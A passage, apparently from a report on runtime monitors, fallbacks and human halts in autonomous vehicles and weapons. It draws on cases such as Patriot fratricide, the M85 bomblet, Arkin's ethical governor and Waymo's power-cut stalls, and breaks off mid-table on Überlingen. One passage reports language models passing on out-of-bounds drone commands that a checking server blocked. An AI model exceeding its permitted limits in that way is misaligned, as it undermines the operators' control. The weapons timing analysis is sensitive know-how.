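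A whole fleet switching to its fallback controllers at once can also be dangerous in itself. A proof that one drone can fly home safely may assume clear air and a free runway, and neither is likely if 99 others are returning to the same airfield. Engineers would have to verify the fleet's fallback maneuvers together, or give the drones different routes and waiting areas.

### Verified monitors and the aircraft standard

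Independent sensors protect against false readings, but not against a mistake in the monitor's own logic. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, addresses this with proofs that a computer checks step by step. It describes a Simplex system for uncrewed aircraft mathematically and treats the primary controller as a black box. To prove the whole system safe, engineers must then show much the same points as in the earlier proof by induction: the system starts safe, it stays safe between checks whatever the primary controller does, and the fallback can keep it safe whenever the monitor switches.

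The method also shows how often the monitor has to check. In one example, two drones fly straight toward each other and the fallback moves one of them sideways. Suppose each flies at up to 15 m/s, they must stay 30 meters apart, and the controlled drone can accelerate sideways at 2.4 m/s². It needs √(2 × 30 / 2.4) = 5 seconds to move 30 meters aside. With half a second between checks, the drones could close at 30 m/s for 5.5 seconds and cover 165 meters, so the monitor must switch to the fallback while they are 165 + 30 = 195 meters apart. In another example, where one drone follows another, trying to prove safety revealed an upper limit on the time between checks.

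These proofs are strong evidence that the switching logic is correct, and having a computer check every step removes one source of human error. But they take the drones' positions and maximum speeds as given. The head-on example also assumes that the other drone keeps flying straight, which an enemy drone might not do. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry.

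F3269, an ASTM International standard practice for aircraft systems that contain complex functions, addresses some of those difficulties. It sets out a Simplex-style architecture with one or more fallbacks, called recovery functions. It also covers the monitor's inputs and how developers should design and test these parts. This gives manufacturers and regulators a common basis for judging a runtime assurance system, including one that supervises a learned controller.

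Following F3269 does not prove that an aircraft's sensors are independent or that its limits are right, so developers have to show both for each aircraft and each use. The standard covers how an aircraft behaves, not which targets it attacks.

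## What would a safe state be for a weapon?

A drone can avoid the ground, other aircraft and every airspace boundary, and still attack a farm truck. Vehicle safety concerns what a machine does as a moving object, such as crashing, while attack safety concerns whom and what it strikes. One guided bomb may have flown exactly as its designers intended when it hit a railway bridge that a passenger train was crossing, a real incident listed by Galliott and Scholz (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*.

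A safe state is one that a system can stay in without causing the harm it is meant to avoid. For vehicle safety, that can be stopping for a car or circling for an airplane. For attack safety, the obvious candidate is holding fire, which is safe only if the weapon can wait without hurting anyone and nobody's life depends on its firing.

### Holding fire in four weapons

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Before the dive, holding fire is usually safe. If the drone has 60 minutes of battery left and needs 20 to reach a landing site, it can circle for 40 minutes while somebody studies the pictures. The target may drive away, but that hurts only the side that launched the drone, unless the target was about to attack someone. A munition that can't land is harder to make safe, because it has to come down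 somewhere with its explosive aboard.

A missile in its last seconds of flight can't wait for a human to decide. Suppose it is flying at 300 m/s toward a military truck and its camera shows a bus pulling up alongside. If it can accelerate sideways at 100 m/s² and must land 100 meters away to spare the bus, it needs √(2 × 100 / 100) = 1.4 seconds, so it has to start turning at least 424 meters before impact. If it is any closer, it is too late, as it was for the vehicle 44 meters from the wall. A human who needed ten seconds to decide would have to begin when the missile was more than 3.4 kilometers away. Switching off the warhead would help, but a 50-kilogram missile at that speed still has about as much kinetic energy as half a kilogram of TNT releases. And turning away is safe only if nobody is at the new point of impact.

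A ship's air defense can hold fire at any moment, but the crew may die if it does. Suppose the radar picks up an object 12.5 kilometers away that is closing at 250 m/s and will arrive in 50 seconds. It is either a missile that would kill 30 sailors or an airliner with 150 people aboard. If p is the chance that it is a missile, holding fire loses 30p lives on average and firing loses 150(1 − p). Counting lives alone, holding fire is better as long as p is below 150/180, or 83%. If the object is either a missile or an empty drone, firing is better at any p above zero. The right fallback therefore depends on what the object might be, and the monitor's output on that is uncertain. Designers can give the system a default, but it isn't a safe state because it may be the wrong choice for the object that is actually there.

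An armed ground vehicle among civilians can stop driving and shooting, which protects the people around it from its mistakes. But soldiers relying on it for covering fire may be killed while it waits. A parked vehicle full of ammunition also stays harmless only while someone keeps enemy fighters and children away from it.

### Mines that disable themselves

International law already requires automatic fallbacks in some weapons. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, took effect in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties to it. It requires two mechanisms in every anti-personnel mine that an army scatters from a distance, for instance by artillery or aircraft:

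- Self-destruction blows the mine up. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- Self-deactivation makes the mine useless when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month and up to ten may still work after four months. If the full 10% fail to self-destruct, only 1% of those may also fail to self-deactivate, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. It is reasonable to hold the backup to a stricter standard because it only needs a battery to run down, while self-destruction needs a working timer and detonator.

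The treaty also accepts human supervision as a substitute. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need neither mechanism if they are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor, and if the army clears them before abandoning the area or hands the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Scattered mines are not exempt, presumably because nobody is there to guard them. For this class of weapon, governments have agreed that an automatic fallback can replace constant human supervision.

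Humans remain responsible for mines that have this fallback. Armies must record where they scattered the mines and when the mines will self-destruct, and must clear or secure any that remain once the fighting stops. The fallback requirement also has gaps. Governments could postpone it for older mines for up to nine years after the treaty took effect, and a similar rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines applies only "to the extent feasible".

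A mine is an easy case for automatic reversion. A timer triggers the fallback, so no monitor has to recognize anything, and the mine can stay disabled forever. Yet even this simple fallback can perform much worse in the field than in tests.

### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet. One artillery shell scatters 49 of them, and each should explode when it hits the ground. If one doesn't, a self-destruct device should set it off shortly afterward. Many governments regarded the M85 as the most reliable bomblet available. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the bomblet's test results with what was left on the ground in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah.

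| Source of the figure | Bomblets that failed to explode |
|---|---|
| Assumption of British commanders in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Trial in Norway, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon, 2006 | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

The sites were not a random sample, because clearance teams report only places where they find unexploded bomblets. But King and colleagues left out bomblets from shells that had not opened properly, and conditions in Lebanon were favorable, with recent ammunition, professional gun crews and mostly hard ground. A gap of around ten to one is too large for the choice of sites to explain.

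The large Norwegian trial of 2006 hardly tested the fallback. The army fired 9,408 bomblets onto hard gravel, where the impact fuze works best, and only 130 failed to explode on impact. Of these, 95 had never armed, and the self-destruct device works only in an armed bomblet. The device could therefore have acted in only 35 cases. It worked in 26 and failed in nine, a failure rate of 26%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 42%. The device cut the share of duds only from 1.38% to 1.11%.

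In Lebanon, about half of the duds that the researchers examined from properly opened shells were armed, so their self-destruct devices had failed as well. The others had not armed and, like the 95 in Norway, their self-destruct devices depended on the arming mechanism that had just failed. A trial of an autonomous weapon could mislead its designers in the same way, because the better the primary controller performs on the test range, the less they learn about whether the fallback works.

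The M85 also shows how people can mistake an unarmed state for a safe one. Some manufacturers and governments counted only armed duds as hazardous. Norwegian researchers tumbled 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded.

The M85 failed much less often than older American bomblets without a self-destruct device, though King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to the device. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study after Lithuania announced in 2024 that it would leave the treaty banning cluster munitions, and its *Notice of Re-release* rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Even that rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, where armies fired an estimated four million bomblets of all types.

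### Which limits can a monitor enforce?

A monitor can enforce a limit if engineers can write it as a condition on things the machine can measure. Several limits on attacks qualify, including the Pentagon directive's limits on area and time.

| Limit | Quantity that must not fall below zero |
|---|---|
| Area | Distance to the boundary, measured from inside |
| Altitude | Height minus the minimum height |
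| Time | Time left minus the time needed to reach a safe place |
| Listed protected sites | Distance from the expected point of impact to the nearest listed site, minus the weapon's danger radius |

The time limit needs special care because a drone can't avoid reaching it by turning around, as it can with a boundary. A drone 40 kilometers from base that flies at 20 m/s needs about 33 minutes to get home, so it has to turn back at least that long before its authority expires.

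Monitors already enforce limits on area and altitude well, as Singletary and colleagues showed with Guardrails on VISTA. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system in which language models fly a drone by sending commands to a server that checks them. In 110 trials, the models received an order to fly outside the permitted area. They declined it 48 times and passed it on 62 times. The server blocked all 62 commands, so the limit, as with Simplex, did not depend on what the primary controller did.

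A list of protected sites is less reliable because it contains only the sites its compilers knew about when they wrote it. It will probably include a hospital that has been in the same building for 30 years, but it won't include a school basement where families took shelter last night.

Distinction, the rule that attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, is much harder to write as a condition. Under Amended Protocol II, an object counts as a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge can therefore be a lawful target when an enemy column is about to cross it and become an unlawful one once the column has gone another way, even though a drone's camera would detect no change in the bridge.

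Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are within a blast radius. But the advantage depends on the rest of the campaign, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) concludes that weighing them must take the current situation into account and will usually involve some form of human control.

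A commander's intent is the purpose behind an order, which subordinates act on when the order no longer fits the circumstances. Soldiers sent to destroy a bridge to stop a column will normally leave it standing if the column surrenders first. A monitor given only the order and the bridge's coordinates has no basis for stopping the attack.

Some researchers think that better software could not remove these difficulties. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) identifies three obstacles to machines following the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, their words change meaning with context, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use mathematical logic and thought experiments to look for fundamental limits on machines' moral behavior.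 *Warfare* (2026) still describes it as controversial whether machines can satisfy such rules.

However, instead of deciding every case correctly, a monitor can enforce a cruder rule that is easy to check, such as no strikes within 500 meters of any building. As with reachability analysis, most errors are then false alarms that block lawful attacks. This could work in a desert or at sea, but in a town the rule would forbid almost every strike, and commanders would be tempted to switch it off.

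*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that militaries turn rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into machine-executable clauses, which a legal officer would review. A system that lost contact would lose its authority at limits set in the mission plan, and for some kinds of attack, several officers' separate checks would all have to allow force. The paper uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. Its limits on authority are well suited to a monitor. But intent written as clauses covers only the changes the commander foresaw, so it is missing from unexpected situations, where it matters most.

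### From collision avoidance to the mission

A monitor can check whether a vehicle is still able to complete its task, as well as whether it is about to crash. Tsai and Hariri (2026) built one that does both in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. A simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal before its fuel ran out. The researchers inserted faults into its high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or driving through a restricted zone, which could make the mission fail even if the driving itself was safe.

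Their monitor simulates several steps ahead and accepts a command only if every predicted state satisfies both the vehicle limits and the mission limits. They compared it with other designs in 108 runs each.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
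| Mission limits, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Vehicle and mission limits, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor never detected a mission fault because it had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults, but usually too late, so the system completed no more missions than it did with no monitor. Monitors therefore need to look ahead for mission limits just as they do for walls. A smaller test in which a neural network chose the commands gave similar results, with the network completing 28% of missions alone, 25% with a vehicle-only monitor and 75% with the full monitor.

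The full monitor still failed in 30 runs. It had switched to the fallback in all of them, but the fallback could only slow the car and follow the lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Holding fire would be a more effective fallback for some mission limits, because a drone can keep its bomb if the monitor rejects an attack, whereas a car still has to drive somewhere after a command is rejected. But a missile near impact, like the car, still has to go somewhere.

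Tsai and Hariri's work shows that runtime assurance can cover any part of a mission that designers can write down, including no-strike zones and expiry times. But it cannot detect whether the mission itself was a mistake. If a planner enters the coordinates of the wrong compound, the monitor will help the weapon reach that compound.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to make a weapon refuse unlawful attacks, including disproportionate ones. According to Communications of the ACM, he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006. He named its central component the "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it allows an attack only if four conditions hold:

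1. The system has identified the target with enough certainty, using a threshold that planners set before the mission.
2. No prohibition applies. Some prohibitions come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the mission's own rules, such as a ban on firing outside an assigned zone.
3. At least one order requires the attack, for example an order to engage enemy convoys.
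4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm to civilians within what the target's military importance justifies.

For the fourth condition, the prototype used a scale of target importance from 1 to 5. Level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. Arkin's team chose these values only for demonstration.

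The team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings, though the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

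The argument for the governor starts with a soldier who isn't sure whether an approaching figure is armed and may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot doesn't need to defend itself, so it can wait for confirmation, even if it is destroyed as a result. Holding fire is therefore a safe state for a robot in some situations where it wouldn't be for a human. The argument is much weaker when the robot defends other people, as a ship's air defense does.

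*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* criticizes the comparison with a steam engine, whose governor involved no conflict of interest between the machine's operator and its control. The paper argues that the people who design and operate a war robot have such a conflict, which makes effective control by Arkin's method impossible. It also argues that moral behavior includes conscience and dissent, not just correcting deviations from a reference action, and that the design confuses laws with moral rules.

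Arkin's design partly addresses the conflict of interest. Changing the stored laws of war requires permission from two people, so a single operator can't delete the ban on attacking hospitals. But both people could belong to the same army, and raising the convoy's importance from 2 to 3 would allow more civilian harm without changing any law. Whoever enters that number makes most of the proportionality judgment, and the governor only applies it. The design also assumes that sensors can accurately tell fighters from civilians, which Arkin's team acknowledged as a major assumption.

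Human Rights Watch objected to autonomous weapons more generally in 2012. Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity report* summarizes its case as being that such weapons lack human qualities that act as legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians. A reply in Lawfare argued that a preemptive ban could erode distinction and proportionality. If machines became better than soldiers at sparing civilians, a ban would still leave the shooting to soldiers. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) opposes autonomous weapons even on that assumption. Its argument rests on the value of a human capacity to act, not on machines' mistakes, so a more accurate governor would not resolve its objection.

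The governor has had little visible effect on weapons. In slides from 2014 published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, Arkin wrote that no military yet appeared to be using AI to reduce ethical violations. Arkin later told Robohub that the team had adapted the governor for health care.

### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz propose a system they call minimally-just AI, or MinAI. Humans choose the target in the usual way. The weapon then checks for a short list of things, such as a red cross, a protected building or a signal of surrender, and aborts the attack if it finds one unexpectedly. MinAI is much simpler than Arkin's governor because it only has to recognize some impermissible attacks, not determine which attacks are permissible. Galliott and Scholz consider this safer because complex moral reasoning by a machine can introduce fatal errors.

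MinAI can cancel an attack but cannot start one. If it works badly, the weapon misses some lawful targets and hits some protected sites that it would have hit without MinAI. Armies could add it to their existing guided weapons without waiting for the dispute over autonomous weapons to end. In the railway example, a bomb that recognized the train early enough could have turned away if it had somewhere harmless to go.

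Critics can object that enemies will paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, and that armies can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. MinAI also responds only to *unexpected* symbols, so if planners know that a red cross is false, they can program that into the weapon before launch. A false cross that planners haven't discovered would still stop the attack.

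Another objection is that small changes to an image can fool a neural network. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on stop signs, and a network classified every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team whose network recognized the same signs every time. According to that team, the first experiment used signs cropped by hand, whereas a real system has to find them in the scene. Galliott and Scholz still call for further research and propose sharing MinAI's code and training images openly so that others can find its weaknesses. In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott also concede that some recognition tasks are harder than others. Recognizing a painted symbol is at the easy end, and recognizing that a wounded fighter can no longer fight is probably near the difficult end.

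People may also take less care if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among MinAI's potential consequences. The M85 bomblet is a precedent. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that its promised low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using it less carefully.

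A rough calculation shows how much complacency would matter. Suppose that without MinAI, five of every 1,000 strikes would hit a protected site by mistake, and that MinAI recognizes 90% of these sites but also aborts 2% of lawful strikes. On average it would prevent 4.5 of the five mistakes and cancel about 20 lawful strikes. Planners would have to make ten times as many mistakes before MinAI stopped reducing the number of protected sites hit. If it recognized only half of the sites, twice as many mistakes would be enough.

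The calculation covers only people and places that MinAI can recognize. A farm truck carries no red cross, so MinAI would not protect its driver, and the driver would be less safe if the planners took less care.

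## How do human halts and automatic stops compare in practice?

People and machines already share the decision to stop in rocket launches, air defense, robotaxi fleets and air traffic control. Accidents in these fields allow a comparison of human and automatic stops on speed, accuracy, workload and responsibility, but only a rough one, because no single emergency has been handled both ways.

### Destroying a rocket in flight

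A rocket that veers off course could hit a town, so launch ranges need a way to destroy it in the air. For decades, safety officers on the ground decided when to do so. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* quotes a safety chief at Cape Canaveral, who describes a room full of people ready to "turn a key and destroy the rocket". In October 2014, an Antares rocket failed moments after liftoff from Virginia, and an officer triggered its destruction before it hit the ground, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Looks to Range of the Future 2028 Initiative*.

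The officers rely on a constantly updated prediction of where the pieces would land if the rocket broke up at that moment. That point moves fast while the engine burns. If a rocket is flying horizontally at a height of 224 kilometers, its wreckage would fall for √(2 × 224,000 / 9.8) = 214 seconds, ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth. If the engine adds 20 m/s every second, the point of impact moves about 4.3 kilometers for each second the officers hesitate, and more than 40 kilometers in ten seconds.

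The Autonomous Flight Safety System, carried on the rocket, tracks its position by satellite navigation and fires the destruct charges if the flight breaks rules set before launch. It first had control of the destruct decision on 19 February 2017, on a SpaceX Falcon 9, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety* reports that on launches that use the system, officers no longer perform this task and the ground transmitters can't destroy the rocket. Officials said they made the change to lower costs and launch more often with the same level of safety, and did not argue that the officers had been making mistakes.

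Before the changeover, the system flew on several launches in a "shadow" mode while officers stayed in charge. This is an easy way to compare a machine's decisions with a human's, but a launch that goes well can only reveal false alarms. Evidence that the system would fire when it should must come mostly from simulations. The U.S. Army's *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone* mentions thousands of them in the analysis of a flight termination system. Engineers can also check the system's rules, because the rules concern positions, speeds and lines on a map.

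Two flights of SpaceX's Starship show how an onboard automatic stop performs in real failures. In April 2023 the rocket began to tumble and the system fired its explosive charges, but SpaceX said the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay, which Elon Musk put at about 40 seconds. The charges were too weak to break it up promptly, and a human officer would have had to rely on the same charges. In November 2023 the upper stage's engines shut down early, and the system detected that the flight had broken one of its rules and destroyed the stage.

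Under the older arrangement, safety officers destroyed Rocket Lab's Electron on its first flight, in May 2017, while it was flying normally. Four minutes into the flight, ground equipment lost contact with the rocket, and the officers ended the flight as their procedures required. eCommerceNews New Zealand reports that a contractor had not enabled error correction on a receiver, which corrupted the position data. Rocket Lab's own equipment showed the rocket on course throughout. Its chief executive blamed "an incorrect tick box", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

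Without data, the officers could not tell a safe rocket from a dangerous one, and the procedure had them assume the worst, so they were not careless. But a timer could have done the same thing. The onboard system avoids this particular failure because it doesn't need the radio link, so its advantage here comes from where its sensors are, not from better judgment. Since nobody can resume the flight of a destroyed rocket, launches are evidence only about who should start a stop.

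### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working with the system as an engineering psychologist. He explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft.

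Patriot did very well against the ballistic missiles it was there to stop. According to a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no missile caused any damage. Hawley considers such engagements too fast and complicated for a human to control directly.

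The first friendly aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification transponder, got no reply, and fired, killing both men aboard.

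A minute is much longer than the two seconds available in some F-16 dives, but the crew lacked independent information. The transponder had probably lost power without any indication in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, although Iraq's arsenal was much narrower. The crew therefore had to decide whether to trust the computer, and the Army had trained them to trust it.

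The British board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The delay would probably have saved two lives, but if the target had been a missile, waiting could have led to the crew's deaths.

After this, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. This was effectively a human halt, because no missile could launch until a person returned a launcher to ready.

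The halt failed in April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so returning the launchers to ready was the last step before firing, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to detect, the interceptor locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The tactical director did not realize he had re-authorized the weapon, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure.

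The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so this stricter halt effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq also fired no more missiles at the areas it defended, so the new rule was never tested against a missile attack.

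Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured against engagements or friendly sorties. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and with some 60 batteries in operation, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of chances for a mistake.

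The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. An Army briefing in July 2003 went further and advised crews to run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But human control would not have removed the danger. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

People can also fail to order a halt when they have the authority to do so and have been warned. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigation into a US Navy ship that shot down a US fighter jet while defending against Houthi missiles. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." After the first report of an engagement, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

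### Why operators agree with the machine

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. According to Hawley's 2007 report, it leads operators to stop checking the system closely and to accept its recommendations without thinking. Hawley found both effects in the Patriot crews of 2003, but traced them to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army drilled its crews in routines and then put inexperienced people in key positions.

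Michael Vane, the general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require of the operator.

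Hawley was not a neutral observer, since the Army had ignored his 1992 warning about Patriot's automatic mode. But the Army's own board of inquiry also criticized the rote drills, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operators who trusted the software.

In the laboratory study *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

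A more recent experiment suggests that the bias depends on what people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may differ in a trained crew under fire.

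These experiments did not test a further difficulty with human halts. If 99 halts in 100 are false alarms, as with the monitor in the earlier example, a reviewer who presses "resume" every time without looking will be right 99% of the time. The reviewer will learn from experience that looking is a waste of effort. The quality of the review then depends on how the reviewer handles the one real alarm in 100, which is the kind of case they have had the least practice with.

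Better training should help somewhat. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot exercises to include "unbriefed surprises", and the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script. He also warned that in an attack by many missiles at once, operators who trust the system too little may hold it back until it is too late.

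### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo told California's regulator that a car waits for a reply once it has sent a request. Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

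Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Together, those stops lasted at least 53 hours.

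The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote employee who deals with one car at a time may be unable to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

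After the Cruise accident, waiting for a person would only have blocked a lane, but during the power cut the blocked lanes were the danger. A stopped car is in a safe state only while few others have stopped around it and nobody urgently needs the road.

Waymo responded by relaxing the human check, which it had introduced early on out of caution. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross "more decisively". This may well be right, given that thousands of crossings went smoothly. But Waymo's statement does not include how often an employee's answer differed from what the car would have done anyway, which would settle the question. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

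### How many reviewers does a fleet need?

Suppose an army operates 200 armed drones. Each drone halts once every two hours, and each halt takes an operator four minutes to review. The fleet produces 100 halts an hour, which need 400 minutes of review. That would keep 400 / 60 = 6.7 operators busy on average, so seven could just keep up.

Queues form even when reviews keep up with halts on average, because halts bunch together by chance. For the ordinary case, the table uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, and assumes that halts are independent and that reviews vary in length around an average of four minutes. The last column gives the time needed if all 200 drones halt at once and each review takes exactly four minutes.

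| Operators | Average wait when halts come at random | Time to review 200 simultaneous halts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 minutes | 116 minutes |
| 8 | 1.6 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 10 | 13 seconds | 80 minutes |
| 100 | Almost none | 8 minutes |

One extra operator solves most of the everyday problem but hardly helps in the emergency. An army that staffed for the emergency would need 100 people, and more than 90 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day, which would create the boredom Vane worried about.

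The drones may not be able to wait that long. The loitering munition described earlier could circle for 40 minutes before it had to leave for its landing site. In that time, seven operators can review 70 drones in ten rounds. The other 130 would have to fly home without a review, so the human halt works at this scale only with an automatic fallback. Simultaneous halts are a real risk, for the same reasons as simultaneous reversions.

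Waymo's figures suggest the same pattern. *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each of the 7,000 crossings during the power cut had needed a one-minute answer, and the requests had been spread evenly over 11 hours, about 11 agents would have been enough. The 70 agents also serve other cities, and the count dates from two months after the power cut. Even so, a shortage of staff on an average day is unlikely to explain the delays. A better explanation is that requests came in bunches, and perhaps also that answers took much longer than a minute.

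When all the halts have one cause, a single reviewer could investigate it and release the whole fleet, which might take ten minutes instead of two hours. But this would also replace 200 decisions with one, so a reviewer who mistook a hostile decoy for a harmless glitch would send all 200 drones back to work with the same fault.

Regulators have only begun to look at staffing. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven self-driving companies, then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate their use of remote operators. Markey's office (2026) argues in a report that a fully driverless car needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup behind the wheel.

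### Opposite orders over Überlingen

A human and a machine trying to prevent the same accident can also interfere with each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. They had been flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that coordinates between two aircraft, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the maneuver themselves.

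BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic nearby. |
| 43 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot obeys. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev continues down. |
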